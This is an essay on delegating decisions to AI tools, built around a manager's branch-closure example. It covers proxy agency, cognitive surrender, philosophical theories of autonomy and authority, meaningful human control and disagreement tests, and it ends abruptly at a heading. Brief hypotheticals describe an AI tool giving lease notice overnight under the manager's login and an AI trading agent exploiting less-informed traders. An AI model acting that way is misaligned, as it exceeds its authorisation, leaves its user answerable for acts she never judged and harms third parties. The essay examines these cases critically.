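# Whether people still own the decisions they delegate to AI tools

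## Delegation, proxy agency and abdication

A person who delegates a decision to an AI tool lets a program do some of the work of deciding but remains the named decision-maker. Most such tools run on large language models, which generate text in response to requests. People use them to analyse documents, compare courses of action, recommend one and write up the result. Like older forms of delegation, this raises the question of whether a person still owns a decision when the work comes back finished and they sign it.

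Suppose a manager in a retail chain must close one of twelve branches. She uploads two years of accounts, the leases and the staff lists, and asks an AI tool to compare the branches. The tool produces an analysis, recommends closing Branch 7 and drafts the announcement to the staff there. She reads the draft, corrects a date and sends it under her name.

Two managers can approve an AI tool's recommendation to close Branch 7 in quite different ways, and the company's files would look the same. The first tells the tool what to weigh, suspects that roadworks outside caused the branch's bad year, looks into it, and concludes that the branch should close anyway. Psychologists call this proxy agency, which means getting what you want through someone or something else that acts on your behalf. The second opens the analysis at ten to five, sees a clear recommendation and signs. If she hasn't judged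 the recommendation and wouldn't think of reopening it, she has abdicated. She is still the decision-maker in name, but the judging happened elsewhere or not at all.

### The parts of a decision

"The decision" to close Branch 7 is really several things, and the manager can hand over any of them while keeping the rest.

| Part | What it settles | What handing it to the tool looks like |
|---|---|---|
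| Goal | What the closure is for | The tool proposes cutting rent as the aim, and she takes it up |
| Options | What is on the list | The tool compares twelve closures and leaves out merging two branches |
| Standards of judgment | What counts for or against a branch | The tool ranks by profit per square metre and ignores the distance to the next branch |
| Choice | Which branch closes | She adopts the recommendation |
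| Execution | How the closure happens | The tool writes the announcement and gives notice on the lease |
| Revision | What would reopen the matter | The tool watches the sales figures and judges which changes are worth reporting |

The share of the work an AI did is a poor guide to how much of the decision a person still owns. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) makes this point by separating who executes a step from who governs the activity. Governing means setting the goal and the criteria, deciding the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. A person can let an AI do all the searching, calculating and writing and still govern, in which case she may lose very little ownership. She can also do most of the steps herself while following a framing and criteria that the AI supplied. Even if she makes the final choice, she may own very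 little of it if the AI has already picked the two options and the standard for comparing them. The paper offers a conceptual framework with propositions for others to test, so it does not show how often either pattern occurs, but the distinction does not depend on how common they are.

In principle, the work can be divided more neatly, with the person stating the goal and the constraints and the system working out the means. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. They add that the vehicle's autonomy reduces human control, since it must sometimes act before anyone could consult a person. The branch closure fits this model less well. A passenger can simply give an address, but when a manager asks for "the branch we can best do without", someone still has to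 say what would be lost by closing a branch, and whether long-serving staff or elderly customers should be considered. If the manager leaves these questions open, the tool's recommendation will rest on its own answers to them, even though it looks like the result of a calculation alone.

Goals can also shift during a conversation. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an analysis of real task-focused conversations that attributed to the AI model between 11 and 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped the user's goal, and reports that users overestimated their own part. These percentages don't measure control. A manager who hears a better aim than her own, thinks about it and adopts it has not lost anything. Still, given these figures, it is unsafe to assume that the goal always stays with the human.

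### Bandura's three modes of agency

In a 2001 paper, and again in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (2006), the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three ways people exercise influence over their own lives. In personal agency, people act directly on what they can control, as the manager would if she went through the accounts herself. In proxy agency, they get others with the necessary resources, knowledge or means to act for them and secure the outcome they want. In collective agency, people pool what they know and act together, as the managers of all twelve branches would if they met and agreed which one should go. Bandura's 2018 review, *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency: Pathways and Reflections*, is organised around the same three modes.

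Bandura did not regard reliance on a proxy as a failing, since nobody can master every field that affects them. People turn to proxies because they lack the means to act themselves, because they think someone else will do it better, or because they don't want the burden of direct control. But in his 2001 account, reliance has drawbacks, especially when people use it instead of developing their own abilities. Their security then depends on someone else's competence, power and goodwill. A manager who has never worked out what makes a branch viable has trouble telling a sound analysis from a bad one, so she depends on the analyses she receives being sound.

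People relied on others to help make and carry out their decisions long before AI. Executives sign letters that their staff wrote. A client tells her lawyer what she wants out of a settlement and leaves the pleadings to him, and a patient consents to an operation that she could not describe in any detail. If people did not own decisions based on somebody else's analysis, hardly any decision in a large organisation would belong to anyone. So the fault of the manager who signs at ten to five cannot simply be that she had help.

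Bandura had people in mind as proxies, but Chai and Railton's account suggests that an AI tool can count as one too. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some of these, and a tool that plans and carries out steps towards a person's goal has more. But the seven do not include being answerable for one's actions, which weakens the comparison with the lawyer.

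A lawyer who ruins a case through carelessness may face a negligence claim. An analyst who leaves a branch out of the comparison will have to explain the omission to the manager. These consequences give human proxies a personal reason to be careful, and they give the manager some ground for relying on work she has not checked line by line. The company that sells the AI tool may have contractual obligations, but the tool itself has no job, licence or reputation to lose.

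An AI tool is also always available. Human advice takes time and usually money, so people use it sparingly, and a manager who hires a consultant has normally decided beforehand what she wants him for. She can ask an AI tool about the closure before she has any view on it, and then ask it every later question too. Ru observes that a single generative system can carry out operations, restate the problem, propose candidates, supply the standards and take part in the checking, all within one task. With human proxies, these jobs tend to fall to different people. When the accountant and the property lawyer disagree about Branch 7, the manager has to consider the matter again herself, which may never happen if one tool does both jobs.

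When a junior analyst is out of his depth on lease law, his writing often shows it, and an experienced manager notices. But an AI tool writes about lease law, staff morale and footfall with equal assurance, whatever the quality of its reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people are likely to skip effortful reasoning when an answer arrives quickly, reads fluently and seems authoritative. They also allow that an answer that violates readers' expectations can prompt them to think more carefully.

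### Four things called ownership

People who say that a manager "owns" a decision may mean that she is accountable for it, that she controls it, that she is its author, or that it feels like hers. All four are usually true of a decision she makes unaided, so the ambiguity does little harm. It matters more when she delegates, because some of the four can then be true without the others.

Accountability means having to explain a decision and take the blame if it goes wrong. A person can be accountable with almost no control. Suppose the tool has access to the company's systems and gives notice on Branch 7's lease overnight, under the manager's login, before she has read the analysis. She will still have to answer for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. In the reverse problem, called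 a responsibility gap, a learning system behaves in ways that nobody could predict or control, so it seems unfair to blame anyone.

A person has causal control when what they do makes the difference to what happens. They can have it without being accountable. An assistant who types the instructions into the tool and, on a whim, tells it to count rent double may determine which branch closes without anyone ever asking him about it. Causal control also doesn't guarantee judgment. The manager who signs without reading has a good deal of causal control, since Branch 7 would stay open without her signature.

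Authorship concerns where the reasoning and the words came from. The manager is the author of the closure announcement if she writes every line herself, even if the board made the decision the week before. The opposite arrangement is familiar in academic publishing. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a paper about defending human thought against over-reliance on AI, declares that its authors used four AI models to improve the language, then reviewed and edited the result, and take full responsibility for the content. They can share the wording with the tools and remain fully accountable without contradiction. But neither a declaration of responsibility nor a manager's signature establishes how closely anyone reviewed the text.

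The feeling of ownership is the most misleading of the four, because the person experiences it directly but has to infer the others. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, describes an investor whose AI trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions to trade as she would. Its trades feel like hers. She approves all its strategies, even as the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders in thinly traded securities. The draft argues that a close fit between an AI's actions and the user's intentions can preserve her sense of authorship while her control shrinks. The paper offers only a theory with predictions, and the investor is hypothetical, but it is easy to imagine the same mechanism in the branch case. The tool's analysis makes the points the manager would have made, in the same order, and by the last page she takes it for her own view.

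That draft uses "proxy agency" for the user's impression that the AI's actions continue her own will. In Bandura's sense, the term describes an arrangement, which can hold whatever the user feels. The difference matters because people can own a decision without feeling that they do. A manager who set the standards, checked the figures and closed a branch she was fond of may say that the numbers decided for her, although she made the decision herself and disliked it.

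None of the four is quite what distinguishes the two managers at the start. In the sense that matters there, a decision is a person's own when it expresses her aims and judgment and she can still revise it. She needn't have written the words or enjoyed the result, but it isn't enough that the decision could not have gone ahead without her signature. Philosophical theories of autonomy differ on what makes an aim or a judgment hers.

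### Offloading, surrender and abdication

Cognitive offloading is handing a defined mental task to a tool while still judging the result. The usual example is using a calculator for arithmetic. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, and explains that the person outsources something narrow but keeps hold of the problem's structure. The manager offloads when she has the tool add up each lease's cost over five years and then considers what the totals mean.

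Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own judgment. They add AI as an external System 3 to psychology's common division between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). In offloading, the person reasons before and after the AI's contribution and integrates it. In surrender, the person has a brief intuitive reaction, gets the AI's answer and responds without deliberating at any point. Shaw and Nave also describe a more extreme route, autopilot, in which the AI's output becomes the response without the person's mind engaging at all. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes surrender as a transfer of agency to the AI, whereas offloading keeps the person's reasoning engaged. Shaw and Nave tested for surrender in experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice.

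People have trouble telling when their own delegation has become surrender. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, describes surrender as the point at which the AI's output has become yours and nothing seems left to check, and he thinks most engineers cross it without noticing. This is one practitioner's impression, but it agrees with Shaw and Nave's remark that users may not know when or why they have deferred. If they are right, asking the manager whether she used her own judgment will do little to establish whether she did.

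What a person delegates also matters. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes having an AI draft a reply, which is ordinary cognitive offloading, from adopting a belief the AI supplied. The AI's draft of the Branch 7 announcement might include the sentence "most of our customers here already shop online." If the manager leaves it in as mere wording and later comes to believe it, the belief may also influence her next closure decision, long after she has forgotten where it came from.

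Surrender can be sensible. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing to do, and a manager who knows that the tool forecasts sales better than she can would be foolish to prefer her own guess. To defer is to adopt another's judgment because of who or what gave it, rather than because one has weighed the reasons, as patients do with doctors. A person can have good grounds for deferring on a question and still keep the decision that depends on the answer.

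For this reason surrender and abdication need separate names, although Shaw and Nave describe surrender as an "uncritical abdication of reasoning itself." Surrender concerns how a person arrived at an answer, even to a small question. The manager might accept the tool's sales forecast without checking it and still weigh it against the staff she would lose and the lease she could renegotiate. She would have surrendered on the forecast without abdicating the decision. Abdication concerns the decision as a whole. A person abdicates when she remains the nominal decision-maker but no longer judges the decision, directs it or is ready to revise it. The most direct way to abdicate is to surrender on the final recommendation, accepting it with no reasoning of one's own.

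A manager can also abdicate gradually. Suppose she reads an AI tool's first branch analysis carefully, finds it good, and then lets the tool review the remaining eleven branches every quarter by the same standards. By the third year, nobody has asked whether those standards still suit the business, and she approves whatever the tool recommends. She may still own the arrangement if she chose it for reasons and would notice when they no longer held. If she would not notice, her approval of a closure in the third year is a formality, however careful she was in the first.

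## What makes a delegated decision a person's own

Most philosophical accounts of what makes a choice a person's own predate AI tools and deal with addicts, hypnotised people and citizens who obey the state. According to some, whether the decision to close Branch 7 is the manager's own depends on her motives, while according to others it depends on how she reached it. A separate debate about political authority is relevant when she follows an AI tool because she thinks its judgment is better than hers.

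### Endorsing the desires behind a choice

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" observes that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that craving not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him wasn't his own, because he had sided with his desire not to act on the craving. A willing addict takes the same drug and is content to act on the craving. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who has no preference about which of his desires moves him.

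On this view, the manager owns the decision to close the branch if she stands behind the desire that led to it. At ten to five she wants the chain to shed its weakest branch, and she also wants to go home. If she signs because she wants to go home, she probably wouldn't defend that as a way to decide which shop closes, and she resembles the unwilling addict taking a dose. The careful manager signs because she wants the company to keep the branches that can support themselves, and she is glad to act on that desire, so she owns the decision even if the tool wrote the whole analysis.

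Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's values. A person has this capacity over a stretch of life, so the manager doesn't lose her autonomy by signing once without thinking, though she might if she made a habit of it. Dworkin also denies that willingly living under the discipline of a monastery or an army in itself makes someone less autonomous. By the same reasoning, a manager who has thought it over and wants an AI tool to pick the branches can remain autonomous while it does so.

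The trouble with endorsement is that other people, and presumably AI tools, can produce it. Suppose the tool's report persuades the manager that a serious retailer judges performance by profit per square metre. She now wants that figure to guide her, and she endorses the closure. Dworkin's early work dealt with such cases by requiring "procedural independence", meaning that hypnosis, manipulation and the like must not have shaped the reflection that led a person to endorse her desires. If the report gave the manager an argument and she assessed it, she has simply learned something. If she adopted the standard because the report mentioned no other, it is much less clear whether she meets this requirement, since nobody hypnotised or deceived her.

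Both philosophers also focus on motives. They say less about the thinking that leads from a motive to a particular choice, which is the part the tool does in the branch case.

### A process that responds to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argued that people need what they called guidance control over their actions to be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain its two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). First, the process that led to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that a person deciding in that way would recognise strong reasons to do otherwise, and act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Second, the process must be the person's own.

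Suppose the manager's tray contains a letter from the council announcing four hundred new homes beside Branch 7. The careful manager, who is trying to find out why the branch had a bad year and whether it will have another, would see that the letter matters. The manager who signs at ten to five would still sign the closure. Her way of deciding does not respond to a strong reason against closing the branch, so it fails the first condition.

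But whether the manager meets the first condition depends on what counts as part of her decision-making process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that when people act through an autonomous system, the system should count as part of their decision-making mechanism. If the tool checks planning notices, it would have ranked Branch 7 higher because of the new homes, so the manager and the tool together would respond to a fact she has never heard of. On this view, she can meet the first condition without giving the branch any thought, provided the tool is good enough.

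The second condition then matters more. For a process to be someone's own, she must have taken responsibility for it. She must see, on appropriate evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She chose that method, so she can't blame the coin for the outcome. By contrast, a person who has been manipulated, indoctrinated or strongly nudged may be acting on a process that she has reason not to regard as hers.

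The coin example also shows that the manager can be responsible for a decision without owning it. If she tosses the coin to choose between closing Branch 7 and Branch 9, she is accountable for the closure because she chose the method, but the result doesn't reflect what she thinks of either shop. The decision expresses her judgment only if she has some reason to think the method picks the branch that ought to close. Unlike a coin, an AI tool might give her such a reason.

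Fischer and Ravizza judge the process that actually led to the action, and consider other scenarios only to learn what that process was like. Their approach accommodates Frankfurt's cases, discussed by Greenspan, in which people act for their own reasons although hidden causes would have produced the same action anyway.

### Wolff on doing as one is told

People who defer also have a process, and it may serve them well, but Robert Paul Wolff thought that they give up some of their autonomy. *In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff, 1970) argues that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience, and it bases this on an account of self-government. In his account, people are responsible for what they do because they can choose. Because they can also reason, they have a duty to take responsibility by trying to find out what they ought to do, which includes acquiring knowledge, examining their motives,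 predicting outcomes and criticising principles. Someone who does this is autonomous, and she may do what another person tells her to do, but never because she was told to.

A person who obeys a command without trying to judge it therefore forfeits her autonomy but keeps her responsibility, which Wolff thought nobody could give away. His description closely fits abdication, since the manager who signs without reading is still answerable for the closure but has stopped governing it.

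Wolff's autonomous person can take advice from others, and she makes it her own by determining for herself whether it is good. She learns about her obligations as mathematicians learn from each other, by following an argument she had not thought of and seeing that it is valid. She does not take claims about them on trust, as one has to take an explorer's reports of distant places. So if the manager reads in the tool's output that closing Branch 7 would leave elderly customers with no shop within ten miles, and sees why that counts against closing it, the judgment is hers even though the thought came from the tool.

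Wolff's argument about obedience can apply to an AI tool even though the tool only recommends and has no standing to command. His own example is a doctor, who doesn't command either. Wolff says that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, and he counts this as giving up his autonomy over his health. He also thinks it is reasonable, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do anything else in a world of technical expertise. So saying that the manager has forfeited her autonomy about leases doesn't imply that she has done anything wrong. People can also forfeit only part of their autonomy, by giving up their judgment on one question, on one type of question or for a limited time.

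Wolff's discussion of democracy contains two cases that are closer to an AI tool than the doctor is. In the first, the members of a community unanimously adopt principles for the compulsory arbitration of economic disputes. A member who later loses before the arbitration board is bound by its decision, but Wolff says he keeps his autonomy because the board's guiding principles come from his own will. In the second, citizens elect a representative on a general platform, and he then votes on matters that neither he nor they had foreseen. Wolff doubts that they are bound by these votes, since the representative has no obligation to vote as they would and no effective way to find out what they want.

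The manager can set up her tool either way. She might decide how much weight to give rent, lost jobs and distance to the next branch, and have the tool apply these weights to all twelve branches. The tool then works like the arbitration board, and even Wolff could accept its unwelcome results as hers. If she asks only which branch the company can best do without, she is in the same position as the citizens with their representative.

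### Raz on deferring for good reason

Joseph Raz thought that deferring to an authority could be a way of following one's own reasons. His 2006 article *The Problem of Authority* discusses what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He called his solution the service conception because it holds that the role of authorities is to serve the people who follow them.

Its central claim is the normal justification thesis. Person A normally has authority over person B if B will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives than by trying to work out what those reasons require. The manager already has reasons that bear on Branch 7, such as the rent, the staff and the customers, whether or not she has noticed them. If she would act on them more successfully by following someone else's directives, she has good reason to do so. A companion claim,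 the dependence thesis, is that directives should be based on reasons that apply to the people who receive them.

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to ...*, describes the remaining part, the pre-emption thesis, which holds that authoritative directives replace the subject's own judgment about what to do. For Raz, a directive replaces some of the subject's reasons, though not necessarily all of them. His standard example is two people who take a dispute about a debt to an arbitrator, who decides it based on the arguments each of them can make. If one of them then weighs the decision against his original arguments, he counts those arguments twice and defeats the purpose of going to an arbitrator.

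The tool's track record is another argument for pre-emption, besides double counting. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager and the tool each predict whether a hundred branches will be profitable in two years. The tool is right about 80 and she is right about 65. They disagree about 35 branches, and the tool is right about 25 of those. If she follows her own view whenever they disagree, she still scores 65 and gains nothing from consulting the tool. If she always follows the tool, she scores 80. She can beat 80 only if she can pick out a set of disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. Perhaps ten of the disagreements concern branches she has visited recently, and she is right about seven of them. If she overrules the tool only on those ten, she scores 84.

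So a better record justifies deference only on matters where the manager has no special knowledge, and she has to know roughly which matters those are. Raz can accept this, because on his account authorities have authority over particular matters and particular people. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. The total of a long addition can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they add up the column again, while a tiny error may be obvious at a glance, as when the total is a whole number but exactly one of the figures isn't. A manager who defers can still reject an analysis that lists thirteen branches when the chain has twelve, because she can see that something is wrong without redoing the analysis.

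Raz would reply to Wolff that a person who defers on these grounds is using her reason to decide when to rely on it. He points out elsewhere that people can't claim to conform better to reasons by reasoning in every domain, since processes that bypass reasoning often do better. If the point of judging for oneself is to do what there is most reason to do, it is hard to see why the manager should insist on judging where she judges badly.

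Himma's title states the standard objection, that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone a right to direct other people. Stephen Darwall developed a related objection, that practical authority has to come from relations in which people can make demands on each other and hold each other to account. These objections are weaker in the branch case than in politics, because the manager has no duty to obey the tool and nobody needs to show that she does. She wants to know whether she may sensibly let its answer replace her own, and Raz's argument is relevant to that question even if it fails to justify governments.

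### Whether an AI tool can meet Raz's conditions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates AI Preemptionism, the view that a user should treat the output of a recognised "artificial epistemic authority" in a given domain, at a given time, as a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces the user's own reasons. Lange finds good grounds for thinking that some systems qualify, at least if such authority requires only being reliable and better placed to know, not having beliefs or intending to communicate. He finds the track-record argument especially compelling for lay people who have no view of their own or whose reasons conflict.

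Each qualification in that formula matters for Branch 7. The authority has to be *recognised*. Raz also held that people must be able to form trustworthy beliefs about who has authority over them and on what, because otherwise the supposed authority cannot help them comply with their reasons. Placani (2021) sees good reasons to doubt that this knowability condition can ever be satisfied, even for the authorities Raz had in mind.

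The manager can check some of an AI tool's answers against results. It forecasts next quarter's sales at twelve branches, and three months later she can compare the forecasts with actual sales. After two years, she has nearly a hundred comparisons and a fair idea of whether the tool forecasts better than she does. But she closes a branch perhaps once in several years. When she closes Branch 7, she never learns what it would have earned if it had stayed open, or whether closing Branch 9 would have been wiser. A tool may therefore qualify as an authority on sales forecasts but have no track record in recommending which branch to close, although both appear in the same report in equally confident prose.

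The *time* in Lange's formula causes a further difficulty. He notes that AI systems can improve their accuracy much faster than human experts can. That is an advantage, but it also means the manager's evidence may be about a version of the tool she no longer uses. She would need some assurance that the new version is at least as good at her kind of question, which a general improvement doesn't guarantee.

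She can check whether the tool's recommendation satisfies the dependence thesis without needing a track record. If the company has promised to keep a shop in every town it serves, but the tool ranks branches only by profit per square metre, its recommendation leaves out a reason that applies to her. She can find this out by asking what went into the ranking and comparing the answer with what she knows the company cares about. She may have to look at the inputs herself, since the tool's account of its own ranking could be wrong.

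Where these conditions fail, the manager can still treat the tool's recommendation as one more piece of evidence and weigh it with the rest. This is a weaker form of reliance than pre-emption, and it is more demanding because she needs some evidence of her own.

### Facts and values

The normal justification thesis can apply to moral questions as well as factual ones, because the reasons that apply to the manager include moral ones. If someone else understood better than she does what a company owes staff who have worked there for thirty years, she might do right more often by following that person. However, Raz adds that authority is justified only on matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, for example, even if they might choose badly.

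The manager's choice probably doesn't fall under that exception. She is acting for a company, and it matters more to the staff of Branch 7 that she chooses well than that she makes the choice herself. If deferring about values is worse than deferring about sales, it must be for another reason.

Part of the reason is that there is little evidence to support the track-record argument. Suppose the tool gives long service half the weight of rent. Waiting three months won't show the manager whether that was correct. She can compare the tool's verdicts with her own or with those of people she respects, but agreement can't show that the tool's verdicts are better. Without evidence that the tool's weighting is better than hers, she has no grounds for letting it replace hers.

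There may also be no single right weighting. Two decent companies could value loyalty differently and each defend its view. In that case, the tool can't help the manager find the right answer, and if it supplies one, it has in effect made the company's choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws a similar distinction, classifying tasks by how far success is a matter of preference or of objective fact. According to the paper, highly subjective tasks typically need repeated feedback and a human to specify the values, while stricter, binary contracts can govern objective ones.

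Wolff's example of the mathematician suggests a better use of the tool. It can show the manager that applying her stated weights would close every branch in a poor district, or remind her of a promise the company made ten years ago. If she changes her standards because she finds these reasons convincing, she has judged for herself. Most practical questions, though, are partly factual and partly moral, including "Which branch can we best do without?" A manager who wants to defer to the tool only on the facts has to separate the factual questions from the moral ones before she asks.

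### Tracking and tracing

The manager uses the tool, but other people built it, sold it and set it up. The literature on autonomous weapons deals with such chains of people. Its principle of meaningful human control holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define this control by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person's job may be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

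The tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system, people and machine together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Good results so far do not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A branch-ranking tool could go wrong in the same way. If earlier managers let the leases run down on failing branches, a tool might rank branches accurately for years by the time left on their leases, then give a thriving branch a low rank because its lease was about to expire.

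The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because no one person understands both, nobody has meaningful control, even though nobody intends any misuse. The equivalent for Branch 7 would be a software company that knows its product handles unusual leases badly and a manager who knows that she must answer for the closure but has never heard of the problem.

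We can also trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, users of complex systems have a duty to check in advance whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who relies on automatic collision avoidance has to check it beforehand, or have others do so, because there is no time in an emergency. The manager can check the tool when she adopts it. If she doesn't, she may be at fault for that failure, even if the recommendation that misleads her comes years later.

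A system can be under meaningful human control without its decisions being the manager's own, because the reasons it tracks may belong to its designers, legislators or policy-makers. A tool that applies head office's priorities, for example, could be under meaningful human control while the manager who signs contributes nothing. The closure is hers only if the tool responds to her reasons, or to company priorities she has made her own, and she is among the people who understand the tool.

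### Agreement and conflict

None of these accounts requires the manager to do the analysis herself. Each allows a different criticism of the signature at ten to five, and together they suggest what the careful manager does differently. She would endorse the aims and standards that guided the choice, and nobody manipulated her into them. The process, including the tool, would have led to a different decision if there had been a strong reason to keep the branch. She knows enough about the tool to say what she can trust it with, and she accepts that she is responsible for the closure.

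The accounts differ on deference that is both well informed and permanent. Suppose a third manager tests the tool for two years, finds that it judges branches better than she does by standards she set, and from then on approves its recommendations without studying them. Raz would say she is following her reasons in the best way open to her, provided she can know that his conditions hold. Dworkin could call her autonomous, since she chose the arrangement on reflection. Wolff's doctor example suggests that she has forfeited her autonomy over decisions about branches, even if sensibly, while his arbitration board example suggests that she has kept it.

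By the definitions used here, she exercises proxy agency as long as she remains ready to revise her decision to rely on the tool. She has judged whether to rely on it, on which questions and by what standards, and these are judgments about how the company's branches will close. If she would no longer notice that the tool had got worse, she would have abdicated, and her earlier choice would only make her answerable, as the drunk driver's does. She therefore needs to know what would make her stop relying on the tool, and she needs a way to find out when that has happened.

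Wolff's view is still partly right even when the third manager has all this. She owns the policy of relying on the tool more fully than she owns any single closure under it. When the staff of Branch 7 ask why their shop is closing, she can explain why she trusts the tool, but unless she has looked at the analysis, she can't tell them what was wrong with the shop.

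## Testing ownership by whether people change course when the AI disagrees

A signature doesn't show whether the manager judged the closure herself, but what she does when her AI tool disagrees with her reveals more. Suppose she goes through the accounts and decides to close Branch 7, and only then opens the tool's report, which recommends closing Branch 9. In the disagreement test, we check whether she changes her decision, and why.

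Her reason for changing course matters more than whether she changes it. The report might mention a penalty clause in Branch 7's lease that she had missed. If she switches to Branch 9 because of the clause, she has reconsidered with better information. If she switches because the tool has usually been right about such things, she is deferring to it, which may be sensible. But if she can say only that the tool recommended it, and has no idea how reliable the tool is, she no longer owns the decision. Staying with Branch 7 is just as ambiguous, since she may have read the objection and found it weak, or dismissed it out of irritation.

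Many managers open the report before they have decided anything, so it has no earlier decision to contradict. For them, we can use the reversal test and ask whether they would have decided the opposite if the AI had recommended the opposite. The manager who signs at ten to five would have closed Branch 9 just as readily if the report had recommended it. The careful manager would have looked at Branch 9's accounts, seen healthy sales and wanted to know why the AI recommended closing it. But a manager who relies on the tool because they have tested it for two years might also have signed for Branch 9, so a decision that would have flipped is a reason to look further but doesn't settle whether the manager owns it.

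In a third variant, the tool still recommends closing Branch 7, but the reason it gives is that the branch's street comes last in the alphabet. A manager who approves that recommendation has not responded to reasons at all, even if Branch 7 ought to close. The tool's good record is a poor excuse, because a reason like that is evidence that the tool has broken down.

Some studies have tested how people respond to bad reasons, mostly in moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied how people revise moral judgments after hearing from a language model. They distinguish being convinced by the model's reasons, which can help a person's understanding grow, from deferring to the model, which can prevent or reverse that growth. When they varied the quality of the justifications, people seldom adopted the badly justified advice, according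 to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised language models. But good reasons may not add much. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, people accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily with reasons than without them. So people may use reasons mainly to screen out nonsense. A manager who objects to a choice justified by alphabetical order has shown that she read the report, but not necessarily that she weighed it.

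### When switching is the right response

Changing course because an AI disagrees is often good judgment. Suppose a manager thinks Branch 7 will still be losing money in two years, and an AI tool predicts that it won't. Suppose also that on such yes-or-no questions she is right 70 per cent of the time and the tool 90 per cent, and that the tool is equally likely to be wrong about a branch whether or not she is.

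She and the tool can disagree in two ways. She is right and the tool wrong in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of all cases, and she is wrong and the tool right in 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. They therefore disagree in 0.34 of cases, and the tool is right in 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, of those, so she should believe the tool when they disagree.

Now suppose the tool is right only 60 per cent of the time. She is right and it is wrong in 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that the tool is right when they disagree is 0.18/0.46, or 0.39. She should keep her answer, though with less confidence than before (0.61 instead of 0.70). In general, if she is right with probability *p* and the tool with probability *q*, the tool is right in a disagreement with probability

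*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)],

which is above one half exactly when *q* is greater than *p*.

A single disagreement can't show whether a manager is weighing an AI tool's advice. That requires comparing how she responds to a reliable tool and an unreliable one. If she changes course whenever either tool disagrees with her, she is not judging the source. If she never does, she is not responding to reasons, since disagreement from a tool that is right nine times in ten is a strong reason to doubt her own decision.

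Believing the tool also doesn't settle what she should do, because the two possible mistakes may have different costs. She could reasonably close Branch 7 anyway if keeping a failing branch would cost more than about four times as much as closing one that would have recovered.

The calculation also needs a figure for the tool's reliability, which the manager must not take from the disagreements themselves. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) explains why with an example in which two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. If one of them is 70 per cent confident of being right each time they disagree, he will end up almost certain that he is the better judge, although he has checked nothing. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend should rely on what he had reason to think of the other's judgment before the dispute. Likewise, if the manager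 assumes at every disagreement that the tool must have noticed something she missed, she will come to think it superior without comparing any of its forecasts with the sales.

A person may take into account what she learns about the circumstances of a disagreement. Elga describes two friends splitting the bill for a modest dinner, one of whom calculates her share as $28 while the other calculates it as $280. They may be equally good at arithmetic in general, but the first friend would have said beforehand that any figure from the other that seemed insane was probably wrong, so she may keep to $28. Elga's reasoning also covers the clear mistakes that Raz allowed people to reject.

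Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects to giving equally reliable people's opinions equal weight regardless of the evidence behind them. He argues that the right response to disagreement depends on all of a person's evidence, including what the original evidence supports. If the manager has read the accounts correctly, they still support her answer after the tool disagrees. This limits the use of the 0.79 figure, which is right for someone who has only the two verdicts and the two track records. A manager who has studied the tool's reasons has more evidence.

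### How far people move

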